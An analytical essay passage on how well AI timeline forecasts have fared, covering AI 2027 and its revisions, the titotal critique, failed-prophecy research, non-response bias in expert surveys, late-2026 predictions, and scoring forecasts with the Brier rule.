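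Other skeptics predicted what kinds of machines were possible. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The technologist Ramez Naam drew the opposite lesson from Deep Blue, telling Popular Science that AI wasn't "trending towards general AI" and that researchers were only building better specialists. But a single language model can now write poems, programs and proofs. With the 2012 claims about toddlers and new algorithms included, the skeptics' list of failed predictions looks as long as the advocates'.

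We can't learn much from either list about who had better judgment. Events can refute a claim that machines will never do something but can't confirm it, so the only settled cases are failures. An advocate who says machines will do it by 1985 is counted wrong if they haven't done it by then, even if she was right about everything except the date.

Skeptics can avoid this problem by giving dates, so that their predictions can be publicly shown to be right or wrong. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He began grading them annually in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

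### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, is the most detailed dated forecast of a rapid takeoff. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research, and superintelligence follows around the end of 2027.

The forecasters disagreed more than the scenario's title suggests. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the scenario's timeline forecast, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, had a median of 2030 for that milestone. His own model gave December 2028, but he chose a later date to allow for mistakes in the model that he hadn't found.

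A physicist who blogs as titotal found problems in the model, which extended METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4 months, then 4.86, and the infinite series adds up to 60 months. Task length therefore becomes infinite within five years, whatever it is today. Even if current AI could complete only tasks lasting a millionth of a second, the model would still predict a superhuman programmer by then. The physicist also objected that the authors had given little reason for choosing this curve and that it fitted the past data badly. Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model.

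By the following summer, Kokotajlo and Lifland had largely stopped relying on task length. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), written with Brendan Halstead, they acknowledged that nobody knows what length would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers. Their milestone is the "automated coder", reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

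In the simple version of the model, the speed-up's excess over one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers currently work twice as fast with AI, that the excess doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. If the current speed-up were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, it would take 44 months. The forecast depends on the starting point, as it should. The model's weakness is that the speed-up is hard to measure, and some of the evidence for it comes from programmers' opinions of their own productivity.

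The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that quantitative progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By the summer, the project put it at 70 to 90 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the project dropped some older predictions from the calculation in between. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, a year in the scenario takes sixteen months, and the project calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

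The AI 2027 forecasters thought their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The next section was less accurate. It predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects, and as far as they could tell, it hadn't. Their largest error was about how much AI would occupy the public. They suspected that they had picked the wrong survey to measure this. They may be right, but forecasters seldom doubt a survey that agrees with them.

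Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI in a 2021 post called "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". But Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, and we hear about the 2021 post because it turned out well. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and some were bound to do well by luck, though luck is a less convincing explanation for a forecast that detailed.

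Another advocate's forecast has fared about as well. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. A scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade away, as clearly wrong. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes the grading easier to check.

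### Moving dates and failed prophecy

Critics compare forecasters who change their dates to preachers who recalculate the end of the world. The Popular Science article described a "cycle of prophecy and embarrassment" that ran from Simon and Minsky to Vinge and Kurzweil, but those four people made separate forecasts. Vinge never changed his forecast window, and Kurzweil has kept his 2029 date for more than two decades, so the comparison applies better to the field as a whole than to its best-known advocates.

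The classic study of failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago woman who predicted that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. No flood came, and according to the book, the members who had waited together then believed more firmly than before and began to seek converts for the first time. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. A person who has given up a job for a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by admitting a terrible mistake or by finding a reason why the prophecy was right after all.

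In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly drew a very different conclusion from newly opened archives. He reports that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. He also reports that the researchers interfered, even inventing psychic messages, and that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the group gave up its belief when the prophecy failed, and critics can't cite it as proof that failed forecasters hold on to their beliefs.

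However, people sometimes rescue a failed prophecy by reinterpreting it. When Christ did not return in October 1844, some of William Miller's followers kept the date but changed the event, deciding that he had entered a heavenly sanctuary that day, where nobody on earth could see him. An advocate would be doing the same if she announced in 2031 that superhuman intelligence had arrived by Vinge's deadline but was undetected on the internet. So would a skeptic who said that proving theorems required real intelligence and, after a machine proved some, decided that it never had.

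A forecaster can keep moving her date back without making excuses for a failed prediction. Suppose she thinks that AI has a 10 percent chance of surpassing humans in any given year. Her median date is then between six and seven years away, and it will still be that far away after each year in which nothing happens. She fits Shermer's joke without contradicting herself. But each uneventful year is also some evidence that 10 percent was too high. If it were right, thirty uneventful years would have a probability of only about 4 percent, so by then she should have lowered her estimate.

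Many forecasters seem to have repeated the same interval without learning from earlier forecasts. In a 2012 study, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. They found no sign that forecasters tended to place it just within their own lifetimes, a habit Shermer had suspected. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh concluded from five case studies that experts on both sides tended to be overconfident.

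A forecaster who learns from evidence should sometimes move her predicted date earlier and sometimes later. If she expects next year's news to push it later, she should move it now. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a bad sign, but Kokotajlo's revisions have gone both ways. When he and his colleagues published a new model in December 2025, journalists reported that they were backing away from their original dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had shifted gradually. Within three months, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

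Another of their changes deserves more suspicion. Since the summer, their forecasts have applied only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't apply if, for example, a government slows it down. This makes sense for readers deciding whether to slow AI down. But if a predicted event hasn't happened by its date, the forecasters can blame any law or voluntary pause, such as Anthropic's six-week delay. They could prevent this by saying in advance how many months they would allow for each kind of slowdown.

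### Who answers the survey

Advocates often cite surveys of experts instead of one person's forecast. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that this would happen by 2040. They invited 549 people, and 170 (31 percent) answered.

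| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Most-cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% |

People at AGI conferences made up a fifth of those invited but more than two-fifths of those who answered. They presumably attended because they took human-level AI seriously, and they gave the earliest dates. The most-cited researchers gave a median of 2050, but that figure also comes only from the 29 who cared enough to reply.

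Non-response leaves a lot of room for error. Half of the 170 respondents expected an even chance by 2040 or earlier. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from 15 to 85 percent, depending on how many of the 379 people who didn't respond agreed. The true share is probably far from either extreme, but it can't be determined from the survey. Selection can also make respondents more skeptical than the whole group invited, for example if busy engineers at AI companies ignore such questionnaires.

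The Forecasting Research Institute reduces this problem by repeatedly surveying the same panel, which includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-range questions. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months both groups raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. Such a change is more informative than a difference between surveys of different people. The panel's dates are still much later than Kokotajlo's. Told to assume that AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The unconditional dates would be later, because they would allow for the chance that it doesn't happen by 2100.

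### What forecasters said in late 2026

Some individuals now expect superintelligence much sooner than they did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected it to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel based this revision on stated evidence, a major part of which was the speed of AI's advance in mathematics, though mathematics is an imperfect guide to AI research.

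The researcher Ege Erdil has seen the same advances but expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Paul Christiano sounded far more alarmed at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

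These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different events. AI could match the best researchers in 2028, as Patel expects, without an intelligence explosion or a takeover. Christiano's "high" risk could mean Erdil's 20 percent, since a one-in-five chance of losing control of the world is high. But it could also mean 70 percent, and without a number nobody will be able to score his forecast in 2029.

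### The Brier rule

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Cost if it happens | Cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
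| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If 2029 begins without an intelligence explosion, Erdil's 20 percent forecast will have a squared error of 0.04. A 90 percent forecast would have an error of 0.81, about twenty times as large. If the explosion comes before then, Erdil's error will be 0.64 and the other forecaster's will be 0.01.

Squaring the error rewards honesty, because forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a skeptic privately believes that an event has a 20 percent chance. If she says so, her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. If she says "never" to sound firm, it rises to 0.20, and if she says 90 percent to get attention, it rises to 0.65.

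A single result can still mislead. Someone who says 90 percent should be wrong one time in ten, and a failure could be that one time. When two forecasters give similar probabilities, one result is very weak evidence of which is better. If one gave an event a 40 percent chance, the other gave it 20 percent, and it doesn't happen, they gave that outcome 60 and 80 percent respectively. The result therefore favors the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.33. Anyone who had even a modest reason to trust the first forecaster more should still do so.

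Long-range forecasts rarely produce enough results to score reliably. Each takes decades to resolve, and a forecaster may make only two or three in a lifetime. Good, Simon and Minsky were all wrong about how far AI would advance in the twentieth century, but they shared an optimism about the young field, so their errors weren't independent.

Short-range forecasts build up a record faster. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year and grades the previous year's. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. A hit rate of 48 percent doesn't reveal much about skill, because the writers could have raised it by predicting obvious things. Two forecasters who put probabilities on the same 69 questions would be easy to compare. If the results were independent and each favored one forecaster by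 an average factor of 1.1, the whole set would favor that forecaster by a factor of about 700. In practice the results wouldn't be independent, because one unexpectedly good model can settle several questions at once.

Skill at one-year forecasts may not carry over to a takeoff, either. Explosive and exponential growth can look alike for a year, so forecasters who expect one or the other could both score well. The useful questions are those on which their forecasts soon differ. Kokotajlo, for example, estimates that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast. If the excess over 1 doubles every five months, the speed-up should be about 6.3 after a year. If it doubles every ten months, the speed-up should be about 3.3, and if progress has stalled, it will still be 2. Before the year begins, the forecasters would have to agree on how to measure the speed-up, preferably with timed trials rather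 than programmers' own estimates. Each would also have to assign a probability to every range of possible speed-ups.
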